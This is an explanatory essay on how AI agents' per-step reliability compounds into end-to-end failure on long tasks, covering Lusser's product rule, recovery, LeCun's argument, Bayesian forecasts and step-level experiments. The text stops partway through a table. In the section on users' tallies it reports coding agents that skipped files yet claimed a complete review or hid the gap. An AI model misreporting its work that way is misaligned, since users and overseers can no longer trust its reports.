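# Per-step and end-to-end reliability of AI agents, and how users judge long tasks

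## Per-step and end-to-end reliability, and the claim about users

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or using a website. Its per-step reliability is how often it gets a single action right, and its end-to-end reliability is how often it finishes the whole job as intended. End-to-end reliability can be far lower than per-step reliability, because a long job gives many chances for error and one error may spoil it. People who hand work to agents have to guess at end-to-end reliability, often after seeing only short pieces of work. Whether they guess too high depends on both how people reason and how agents fail.

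Suppose an employee asks an agent to arrange a trip to a two-day conference in Lisbon. The agent reads the dates from the employee's calendar, searches for flights, chooses a pair within the budget, enters the passenger's details and pays. It then searches for hotels near the venue, works out which nights the flights require, reserves a room and saves the receipts. Finally, it fills in the expense form, attaches the receipts and submits the form. Each action or decision by the agent is a *step*, so this task has twelve. A *run* is one attempt at the task, from the request to the submitted form. *Per-step reliability* is the probability that the agent does a single step correctly, and *end-to-end reliability* is the probability that a whole run reaches the intended result, which here means the right flights, a room for the right nights, and a form that the accounts department will accept.

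One mistake shows how much the two can differ. The outbound flight leaves on the evening of the 12th and lands on the 13th, but the agent books the room from the 12th. The hotel's website accepts the booking, the receipt arrives, the expense form goes through, and the agent reports that it has finished. The traveller lands to find that the hotel gave the room away because nobody checked in on the 12th. This run is a *silent failure*, meaning that it ended as if it had succeeded although the agent had not done the task. If the agent had compared the hotel confirmation with the flight times and changed the reservation, that would have been *recovery*, which means noticing and undoing an error before it spoils the result.

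If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and every step must succeed, a 12-step run succeeds about 89% of the time (0.99^12) and a 100-step run about 37% of the time. The agent averages one error per 100 steps, but the errors are unevenly distributed across runs. About 37% of 100-step runs contain no errors, another 37% contain exactly one, and the remaining 26% contain two or more. Success rates fall faster for a weaker agent. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a success rate of only about 60% for a 10-step task at 95% reliability per step. These calculations assume that errors are independent and never corrected, but both assumptions are often false for real agents.

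### What counts as a step

A per-step reliability figure means little unless the reader knows what counts as a step. The Lisbon trip was divided into twelve steps, but the same job in a web browser could easily take a hundred clicks and typed entries. An agent that handles each of the twelve steps with 99% reliability books the trip correctly 89% of the time. If each click or entry is counted as a step instead, the same agent needs 99.88% reliability per step to get the same result.

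Researchers count an agent's steps differently. A coding agent typically writes out some reasoning, takes an action such as running a test, and receives a result. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) treats that whole cycle as one unit, while *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts the thought, the action and the result as three separate steps. OpenHands, one of the agents in the first study, stops after at most 100 cycles, which could be 300 steps by the second study's count.

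Per-step reliability also depends on what counts as a correct step. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a set of 305 tasks that agents carry out on a computer screen, runs averaged 55.1 steps and ranged from 5 to 149. Human annotators found that 59.8% of steps moved some part of the task forward, yet the agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals into which the tasks divide. Most of the unproductive steps evidently did no lasting harm. Scrolling past the right hotel, for example, wastes only a few seconds, though paying for the wrong one may ruin the whole trip. The 59.8% figure therefore shouldn't be treated as per-step reliability. Multiplying it through 55 steps would put the chance of a successful run below one in a trillion.

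Steps are also a difficult measure of how long a task is. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, and treats this as a property of the task, whoever attempts it. In practice, the count depends heavily on the tools. An agent with a direct connection to the airline's booking system may do in one action what takes another agent thirty clicks. The survey also separates the agent, meaning the model and its prompting, from the "harness", the surrounding software that runs tools, stores notes and retries failed actions. Users deal with both, and an end-to-end success rate measures the two together.

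For these reasons, many researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. That time doesn't depend on the agent, and users can understand it without reading a log. It is also the unit for the *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Human time also tracks step counts fairly well, at least on one recent benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) had two annotators time each task, then grouped the tasks into under 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and over two hours. Agents needed 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the shortest tasks and on none of the longest. They needed 301 to 450 steps on 18.9% of the shortest tasks and 42.9% of the longest.

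The match is loose, though. Agents still found 44.4% of the under-30-minute tasks hard, which the benchmark paper attributes to the demands of seeing and operating a screen. For example, an agent may struggle to pick a date from a pop-up calendar, which a person can do without thinking.

### Lusser's product rule

Engineers met this arithmetic long before anyone could delegate a trip to software. It bears the name of Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on missiles, and it concerns components *in series*, meaning that the failure of any one of them brings down the whole system. The reliability of such a system equals the product of the reliabilities of its parts, provided the parts fail independently:

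R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Henney (1956), in *Reliability Factors Ground Electronic Equipment*, credits Lusser with an example that happens to have the same numbers as the 100-step trip. In it, equipment with 100 parts, each 99% reliable, works 36.5% of the time. Henney cites a 1953 article by Lusser.

How Lusser came to the rule is less certain. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, describe him as a mathematician whom the Germans hired as a consultant during the Second World War, after the first ten V-1 missiles had all failed, and who quickly derived the product law. In The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, Reid Collins, a journalist who had interviewed Lusser in the 1950s, describes him as an aircraft designer who engineered the V-1 himself and later headed the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal, the American army's rocket centre in Alabama. The two accounts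 are hard to reconcile, and Høyland and Rausand attribute the story of the ten failures to reports made after the war. Papers from the 1950s are better evidence, and show that missile engineers commonly used the rule, though not always under Lusser's name. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, did the same calculation without mentioning Lusser, and found that a missile with 50 components, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, while one with 300 works 5% of the time.

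Carhart also faced the problem of how finely to divide a system into components. For 95% of missiles to work, each component must be 99% reliable if the engineer divides the missile into five large components, or 99.9% reliable if the engineer divides it into 50 smaller ones. Similarly, the Lisbon trip can be divided into errands or into a larger number of clicks, each of which must be more reliable than an errand.

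The rule can mislead people who apply it to systems that do not meet its conditions. Lusser told Collins that "man can never go to the moon", because too many things could go wrong on the way. He died in January 1969, a few months before the first crewed landing. Carhart had already shown that a backup can make a system more reliable than the product implies. If a guidance system works 75% of the time, adding a second one that stands by to take over raises the figure to 94%, without improving either unit. An agent that checks its own bookings, or that can cancel and start again, also has more than one chance at a step.

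Human work is a closer parallel to an agent's work than vacuum tubes are, because people notice some of their mistakes. Swain's *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963) multiplied the reliabilities of human actions, as engineers had done for parts. In one example, a radio operator reads a five-digit number to a pilot. Swain put the chance of reading the number correctly at 0.9985 and the chance of speaking it correctly at 0.9994, which together give an error rate of about 0.002. If a second, equally accurate operator checked the first and their errors were independent, both would fail about four times in a million. Swain rejected that estimate because people who monitor a colleague tend to assume that the colleague is right. Drawing on studies of factory inspectors, Swain gave the checker a 15% chance of missing the error, which made the combined error rate 0.0003,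 about 75 times the rate under independence. The 1963 method thus already adjusted the product for dependence between actions, and it made a separate allowance for operators who correct themselves.

### Four premises about users

None of this arithmetic says anything yet about what users believe. The claim that they underestimate failure on long tasks has four parts:

1. An agent's chance of failure rises with the length of the task.
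2. Users mostly see short runs, or runs that succeeded or seemed to.
3. Users do not correct for length when they carry over what they have seen to a longer task.
4. Their forecasts for long tasks are therefore too high.

Each of these can be false on its own, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Evidence on the first claim, about reliability, comes from theory, step-by-step experiments and benchmarks. The claim has a weak version, that longer tasks fail more often, and a strong version, that they fail as often as the product rule predicts. The weak version can hold when the strong one doesn't. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents worked through chains of up to 20 dependent tasks and also attempted each task separately. The model GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate tasks, so the product rule predicts that it would pass about 35% of the 20-task chains. It passed 72.7%. Part of the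 gap may come from the grading, since a chain could pass without meeting every intermediate check that the separate tasks imposed. *APIFlow-Bench* suggests that genuine competence explains some of it too. Even the weak version has exceptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task by breaking it into small pieces and controlling errors within each.

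Researchers also disagree about why long runs fail. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that per-step accuracy falls within long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents make no more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, and that long runs fail because agents rarely catch their first mistake. The two findings may be compatible. If an agent books the wrong nights early on and never notices, many of its later steps will be wrong as a result, so accuracy will drop in the last third even if the agent makes no new mistakes.

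The second premise is about exposure, and testing it means looking at what people delegate and what comes back. It could easily be true of someone who occasionally asks an agent to book a restaurant, and false of a travel office that sends it forty trips a week and hears from every stranded traveller. Silent failures complicate the test. The employee whose conference is a month away will count the Lisbon run as a success until the night of arrival, and may delegate several more trips in the meantime. Users' beliefs depend on the success rate they can see, which may be higher than the true rate even for people who delegate long tasks all the time.

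A user who has seen only short runs go well may not expect the same of a long one. Many people who have never heard of Lusser would say that a longer job leaves more room for things to go wrong. The third premise concerns this reasoning, and two bodies of experiments bear on it. Psychologists have studied how people judge *conjunctive events*, which happen only if every one of several component events happens, and *cumulative risk*, the chance that a harm occurs at least once over repeated exposures. Other researchers let people watch an AI system work and then ask them to predict what it will do next. The psychology experiments are less direct evidence, because a user judging an agent seldom knows the component probabilities. Users may also allow for length by too little or too much. Someone who multiplied the *APIFlow-Bench* figures together would have forecast a 35% success rate, less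 than half of what the agent achieved.

The fourth premise follows from the other three only with the added assumption that users start from a roughly accurate view of the agent's short runs. If an agent completes 90% of short errands and 35% of jobs ten times as long, a user who believes the 90% figure and doesn't correct for length will greatly overestimate the agent on the long jobs. A distrustful user who expects it to complete 30% of tasks of any length doesn't correct for length either, but doesn't overestimate it. Users can also overestimate an agent without extrapolating from short runs. Someone who knows agents only from advertising may expect far too much of one on a long task.

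Researchers can settle the fourth premise directly only by comparing users' forecasts with outcomes. They would have to ask users, before they delegate a long task, how likely the agent is to finish it, and then let the agent attempt that task or similar ones many times. One ruined trip does not refute a forecast of 80%, because a well-calibrated user, whose stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, should see one in five such trips go wrong. Direct tests appear to be scarce, so most of the case for or against the fourth premise has to be inferred from evidence on the other three.

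## The theory of compounding errors and of judging from a few successes

Someone who knows an agent's error rate per step can calculate its chance of finishing a task of any length, and the case for expecting failure on long tasks starts from this calculation. Users never see the error rate, so they have to estimate it from a handful of finished tasks.

### From steps to whole tasks

If an agent gets every step right with the same probability p, Lusser's product rule gives it a probability pⁿ of completing n steps. To find the length at which success falls to a chosen level s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

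n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5 this gives 68.97 steps, so the agent completes a 68-step task slightly more than half the time and a 69-step task slightly less than half the time. When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −e, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69/e.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Longest task with at least 90% success | Longest with at least 80% | Longest with at least 50% |
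|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 2 steps | 4 steps | 13 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 10 steps | 22 steps | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 105 steps | 223 steps | 692 steps |

An agent can reach 90% success only on tasks up to about 15% of the length at which it succeeds half the time, and 99% success only on tasks under 1.5% of that length.

Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes feasible tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) stress this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To keep doubling the 50% length from a single step, a developer has to raise per-step reliability from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%, when the length reaches 64 steps. The first doubling takes 21 percentage points and the sixth takes only one. A chart of accuracy on short tasks would therefore suggest that progress was stalling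 while the length of feasible tasks grew exponentially. But each doubling still requires the developer to roughly halve the error rate, and the last errors may be the hardest to remove, which the algebra can't confirm or rule out.

Like the product rule, the formula assumes independent errors and no recovery. It also assumes the same reliability at every step and on every task. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions for illustration and drop them in their experiments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a more general form, based on the *hazard rate* λ, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far:

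end-to-end reliability = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

This equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it does not assume independence. It reduces to pⁿ when λ is constant. For a real agent, λ may change during a run and differ between tasks.

### Recovery

An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors leaves 0.2% of steps wrong. Over 100 steps, it succeeds 82% of the time (0.998^100), compared with 37% without repairs. Its success rate still decays exponentially, but takes about 346 steps to fall to 50%.

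Some agents repair far fewer than 80% of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a stronger model to judge runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. By that model's count, Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.74% of its erroneous steps. At that repair rate, an agent that makes errors on 1% of its steps would succeed on only 44% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% without repairs.

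Repairing some errors may also help little if others remain. Among 727 runs that contained errors, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. This is roughly what we would expect if one unrepaired error is usually enough to make the task fail. But the comparison is between different runs, and errors may be easier to repair on tasks that are easier to complete. The 20.6% also shows that some unrepaired errors don't prevent completion.

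Recovery takes time, and a run can end before it happens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, the figure rises to about 60%. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. A contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail, so one in six errors leads to failure. The effective error rate is therefore 0.5% per step, and 0.995^100 is 61%.

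In the version without recovery, only about 5% of runs are clean at step 100, and roughly half of the runs that have not failed outright are contaminated. If the task ends there, the contaminated runs are silent failures, like the Lisbon trip with the wrong hotel night.

Recovering from errors also makes runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the operations a task requires from those a run contains, and notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation run. A long log may therefore reflect the agent's errors more than the task's difficulty, and the agent can make new errors at each extra step.

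A system can also catch errors before it acts on them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe the system behind the million-step result mentioned earlier. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, and which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. For each move, the system queries a language model repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and has only one rival, the vote picks the right move with probability

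pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 99% and a lead of four votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the system completes a million moves about 99% of the time. The formula assumes that the votes are independent and that the right answer is more common than the wrong one. If the model misreads an instruction the same way every time, extra votes repeat the mistake. Swain's human checkers weren't independent either, because they tended to assume that a colleague was right. Meyerson and colleagues also assume that the task is already divided into steps, which is true of the puzzle but not of a request to arrange a trip.

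### Uneven difficulty

Tasks differ in difficulty, which an average per-step reliability doesn't show. An agent that is 99% reliable per step on every task completes 37% of 100-step tasks. Suppose another agent never errs on half of its tasks and is 98% reliable per step on the other half, so its average is also 99%. It completes all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall. Both agents make the same number of errors on average, but the other agent's errors are concentrated in fewer runs, and further errors do no more damage to a run that has already failed.

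Differences between the steps of a single task don't help in this way. If every task had 50 perfect steps and 50 steps at 98%, the agent would succeed 36% of the time, about the same as if all 100 steps were at 99%. If every task had 99 perfect steps and one that the agent could never do, such as getting past a login page, average reliability would again be 99% but the agent would never succeed.

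Repeated runs can reveal which tasks are hard. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4o, now an old model, on simulated retail customer service. It succeeded in 61% of single runs, and its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task was 25%. If the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, that chance would have been 2% (0.61^8). The model was evidently dependable on some tasks and poor on others, so its 61% average would have misled users with either kind of task.

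Mixed difficulty can also make agents seem to become more reliable during a run. In the example with easy and hard tasks, half of the runs start on hard tasks, but 88% of the runs that survive 100 steps are on easy ones. The average hazard rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%, although no individual run has become more reliable. A falling hazard rate in pooled benchmark data may therefore mean only that the runs on hard tasks failed early.

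### Errors that lead to more errors

Agents work from a record of what they have already done, so an early mistake can cause later ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates the chance of an error at step t as q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the error rate on an error-free record and c is how strongly earlier errors raise later risk. If q were 1% and c were 2%, the chance of an error would double by step 36 and reach 7% at step 100. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

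How much this matters depends on recovery. If any error ruins the run, later errors make no difference, and an agent with a 1% error rate on a clean record still completes 37% of 100-step tasks. The effect appears when agents can repair errors but the mistakes stay in the record. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors completes 82% of 100-step tasks. If its error rate rises to 5% for the rest of the run after its first repaired error, it completes 66%.

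Someone who had tested this agent only on short tasks, where it seldom has to work from a record containing its own mistakes, would overestimate it on long ones. A researcher could also underestimate the agent by averaging its step accuracy over long runs and multiplying that out, because the average would include all the errors that follow a fatal one. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when errors had been planted in their histories, though models that reason before answering did not.

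Success can also fall faster than pⁿ for other reasons. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks dropped sharply at some length, typically between about 10 and 300 items, which is far less text than the models can take in at once. If errors were independent, the logarithm of the success rate would fall in a straight line as tasks lengthened. It fell faster in these tests, and the study describes this with a model in which errors at different positions reinforce one another. Mixed difficulty has the opposite effect, so a curve that looks exponential may result from several departures from pⁿ that cancel out.

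### LeCun's argument and the replies

The best-known use of the product rule in AI is an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, against the language models that most agents run on. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the text before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pictured all possible texts as a branching tree and the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

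Tokens are much smaller than an agent's steps. If e were 1%, half of all answers would be wrong after about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A 500-token step that succeeds 99% of the time implies only about two fatal errors per 100,000 tokens. So for a capable agent, either token errors are extremely rare or most of them do no lasting harm.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun acknowledges that the argument assumes errors are independent, which he calls "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether a model trained on mostly true text might be drawn back towards the truth. LeCun said no, arguing that developers can train a model to answer common questions, but that training covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. His reply is about unfamiliar questions and would apply equally to a one-line answer.

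LeCun has not softened his conclusion since. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes him repeating it in September 2025. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI.

The shortest reply to LeCun's argument is that models correct themselves. In *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a 2023 forum discussion, one commenter said that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The probability of error then falls after rising, which cannot happen in LeCun's formula. Another commenter said the same argument would imply that science and evolution fail, since they also build on their own output, but both have ways of removing errors.

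A defender of LeCun in that discussion made a different argument. If a model's predictions differ at all from the patterns in human text, its output resembles its training data less and less as it writes. The model then has few examples of how to continue sensibly or recover. Someone replied that improbable text need not be wrong, since a question usually has many acceptable answers. The defender then suggested that some abilities would hold up better than others. Grammar might never break down, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct sentences. Scientific papers should be harder, because their authors do most of their correcting in private. By the end, the defender was less convinced that language models were doomed.

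More formal work on decay also depends on whether later text can undo an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses how quickly the chance of an acceptable output falls with length, and assumes that extending a text never brings it closer to the correct one. That assumption may suit a task in which every word has to match a reference, but it doesn't suit an agent that can go back and change a hotel reservation.

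Another reply comes from learning theory. Training a model to predict the next token of human text is a form of *behaviour cloning*, in which a learner copies an expert's actions from recordings. In the traditional analysis, small errors lead the learner into situations the expert never met, and when every step earns a reward, the learner's shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this growth is avoidable. The number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the task's length if the total reward stays within a fixed range, and the learner trains with the logarithmic loss (the usual choice for language models), uses the same parameters at every step, and can in principle match the expert exactly. Roughly, a longer demonstration contains more to learn from, so the error per step can shrink as the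 number of steps grows. In the paper's tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, learners did no worse on longer episodes.

The result assumes that the learner can match the expert, which is a demanding assumption for a model that imitates all the text on the internet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed that when the learner can't match the expert, next-token training may yield a model whose error over whole sequences exceeds that of the best available model by a factor that grows with sequence length. An improved training method can limit this factor to roughly the sequence length, and no next-token method can do fundamentally better.

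Even that is far from exponential growth. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) does find exponential growth, but for continuous control, as in robotics. It contrasts this with imitation of discrete tokens, where errors grow at most polynomially. These theorems compare a learner with the expert it copies. They don't show that either can complete a given task, and they don't cover agents trained further on the outcomes of their own attempts.

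Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question whether all tokens carry the same risk. Drawing on earlier studies, they estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context, such as factual claims and references back to something said earlier. Their formula gives these k key tokens one error rate and the other n − k a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

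If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are safe, the answer is correct 40% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token, the figure would be 0.004%. But if the number of key tokens (k) grows in proportion to the total (n), success still decays exponentially, though more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore add the hypothesis that k grows more slowly than n and may level off, in which case extra length would eventually stop reducing the success rate. They present this as a synthesis of other people's findings and say that nobody has yet measured k and the error rates for key and other tokens on a single benchmark. The hypothesis looks least plausible for tasks that are long because they contain many decisions, such as booking forty trips, which involves about forty times as many consequential choices as booking one.

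Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and proposes testing whether it describes real systems by fitting two models to data on success and length. One model assumes that errors are independent and permanent, and the other allows some chance of recovery at each step. If the recovery model fits better, LeCun's formula is valid mathematics but describes a system that nobody uses. Miranda expects the main contrast to be between systems with and without a *verifier*, a program that checks each piece of output and lets the model try again. This distinction is useful for agents because a coding agent can learn from tests that its program is broken, whereas the hotel's website in the Lisbon example accepted the wrong night without showing an error. LeCun's formula is therefore a poor general law for agents, but it may be a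 fair approximation for tasks in which nothing exposes an error.

### What five clean runs show

Users have to infer p from what they see. Suppose a user has watched an agent complete five ten-step tasks without an error, 50 steps in all, and is thinking of giving it a 100-step task. The user can forecast the result by starting with a *prior*, which is how plausible each value of p was before any evidence, and then reweighting each value by how well it predicts the 50 error-free steps.

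A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Since an agent with reliability p produces 50 clean steps with probability p⁵⁰, the new weight on each value is proportional to p⁵⁰. The weights must add up to one, which makes them 51p⁵⁰. The chance of m further clean steps is the average of pᵐ under these weights:

∫₀¹ 51p⁵⁰ · pᵐ dp = 51 / (51 + m)

The forecast chance of success is 51/61, or 84%, for another ten-step task and 51/151, or 34%, for the 100-step task. The same record therefore justifies a good deal of confidence in the next short task but implies that the long one is more likely to fail than succeed.

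A user who assumes the agent's perfect record will continue will forecast 100%, which is too high. A more careful user might estimate the per-step reliability p at 51/52, or 98.1%, and raise it to the hundredth power, which gives 14%. This is too low because p is uncertain. It may well be 99.9%, and the possibility of a very reliable agent raises the average chance of success on a long task, just as a share of easy tasks did earlier.

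The choice of prior affects the forecast much more for the long task than for the short one. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform prior, gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. It raises the forecast for another ten-step task from 84% to 91%, and for the 100-step task from 34% to 58%. A belief that the agent might be perfect can have an even larger effect. A user who starts with a 1% probability that the agent never errs on such tasks, and spreads the rest uniformly, should forecast 56% for 100 steps. A user who starts with a 50% probability should forecast 99%.

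Fifty steps without an error are too few to distinguish a perfect agent from one that errs once in 200 steps, so a user's forecast for a long task depends mostly on their starting beliefs. This complicates the claim that users misjudge agents. Someone who has seen five short successes and forecasts 90% for a long task may be neglecting length or may be reasoning correctly from an optimistic prior, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

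People who would rather not choose a prior can ask which error rates the record rules out. If an agent completes N steps without an error, any error rate above about 3/N would have produced an error-free record less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It comes from solving (1 − e)ᴺ = 0.05, since ln(0.05) is close to −3. Fifty steps without an error rule out error rates above roughly 6%. An agent at that limit would complete only 55% of ten-step tasks and about one in 400 tasks of 100 steps.

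To show that an agent completes at least 90% of 100-step tasks, a user would need to see it complete 29 of them without a failure. Reaching the same confidence with ten-step tasks would take 285 without a failure. The 29 long tasks are better evidence, because the short ones support the conclusion only if steps are as reliable in long tasks as in short ones. One reason to doubt this is that an error can cause more errors later in the task.

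### Why a user's tally may be too high

These calculations are valid only if the record is accurate and representative, and a user's own tally is often neither. Many users will see a perfect record just by luck. If 1,000 people each give five ten-step tasks to an agent that is 98% reliable per step, about 364 of them will see no failures, although the agent would complete only 13% of 100-step tasks. Those 364 are probably the most likely to keep using the agent and to recommend it.

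Users also choose which tasks to delegate. In the earlier example, where the agent never errs on half of its tasks, a user who delegates only that easy half will see a perfect record but learn nothing about the hard half. A single attempt at a hard task can be better evidence about the next one than a thousand successes on easy tasks.

Even one silent failure can make a forecast much too optimistic. If one of the 50 steps was wrong but the user missed it, the uniform prior gives a 34% chance of success on the 100-step task. Counting the error lowers that to (50 × 51)/(150 × 151), or 11%, about a third as much.

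Agents' reports are a weak safeguard against this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. In another study, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a wrong but plausible value in only 59%. Sometimes the surrounding software is at fault. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

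Retrying inflates the tally further if the user counts finished tasks and forgets the failed attempts. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 60% of its runs at some task, and 21% of its failures give no immediate sign that anything is wrong. The 21% figure comes from another study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, in which researchers injected faults into messages between agents. A user who tries again after every visible failure, for up to three independent runs, will record 97% of tasks as done, but the agent will really have done 85% of them. If the user leaves the agent to run once overnight, unattended, it will succeed 60% of the time.

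## Experiments that follow agents step by step

Researchers can test whether real agents' errors are independent and equally likely at every step, as the formula pⁿ assumes, by recording whether each step was right. Some use artificial tasks in which every step has a known answer, and others ask people to mark the steps of realistic runs.

### Errors that cause errors

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out the plan, so they designed a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and state the new total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary contained all the knowledge needed, so each step required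 only one lookup and one addition.

The first models they tested were open ones with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had an error-free total in fewer than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect first step. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the fall was not just old mistakes carried forward.

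Accuracy probably fell because the conversation grew longer or because the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a fully correct history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. One plausible reason is that these models learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another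 wrong sum.

Earlier errors had little effect on models trained to reason before answering. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did as well after a history of only wrong answers as after an error-free one. The researchers found that the models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which may be why errors there did no harm. Other remedies worked less well. Asking models without this training to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect. Asking them to check their earlier answers first helped the Gemma3 models for a while, but the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of room sooner. Showing a model only its last few turns helped, but this suits only tasks in which the older turns no longer matter.

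Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of additions each model could complete in one turn at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, managed no more than six. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 additions. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

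Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, so the researchers also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning occurs there. They judged that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. The failures also can't show whether early errors caused later ones, because an agent given a task beyond its ability will make repeated errors either way. Only the experiment with edited histories can separate the two explanations, and it tested only the running sum.

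### How errors bunch in realistic runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* provides a much larger record of realistic work, covering 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 were in a computer terminal (which the paper calls computer use), 565 were software repairs and 102 were analyses of biological data. The software and computer-use runs are by 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A step is one cycle of thought, action and result. Annotators marked a step wrong if the agent committed to something that was mistaken given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution.

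Errors came in clusters. In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The paper's counts of runs and steps make it possible to work out what this does to pⁿ:

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 30 | 31 |
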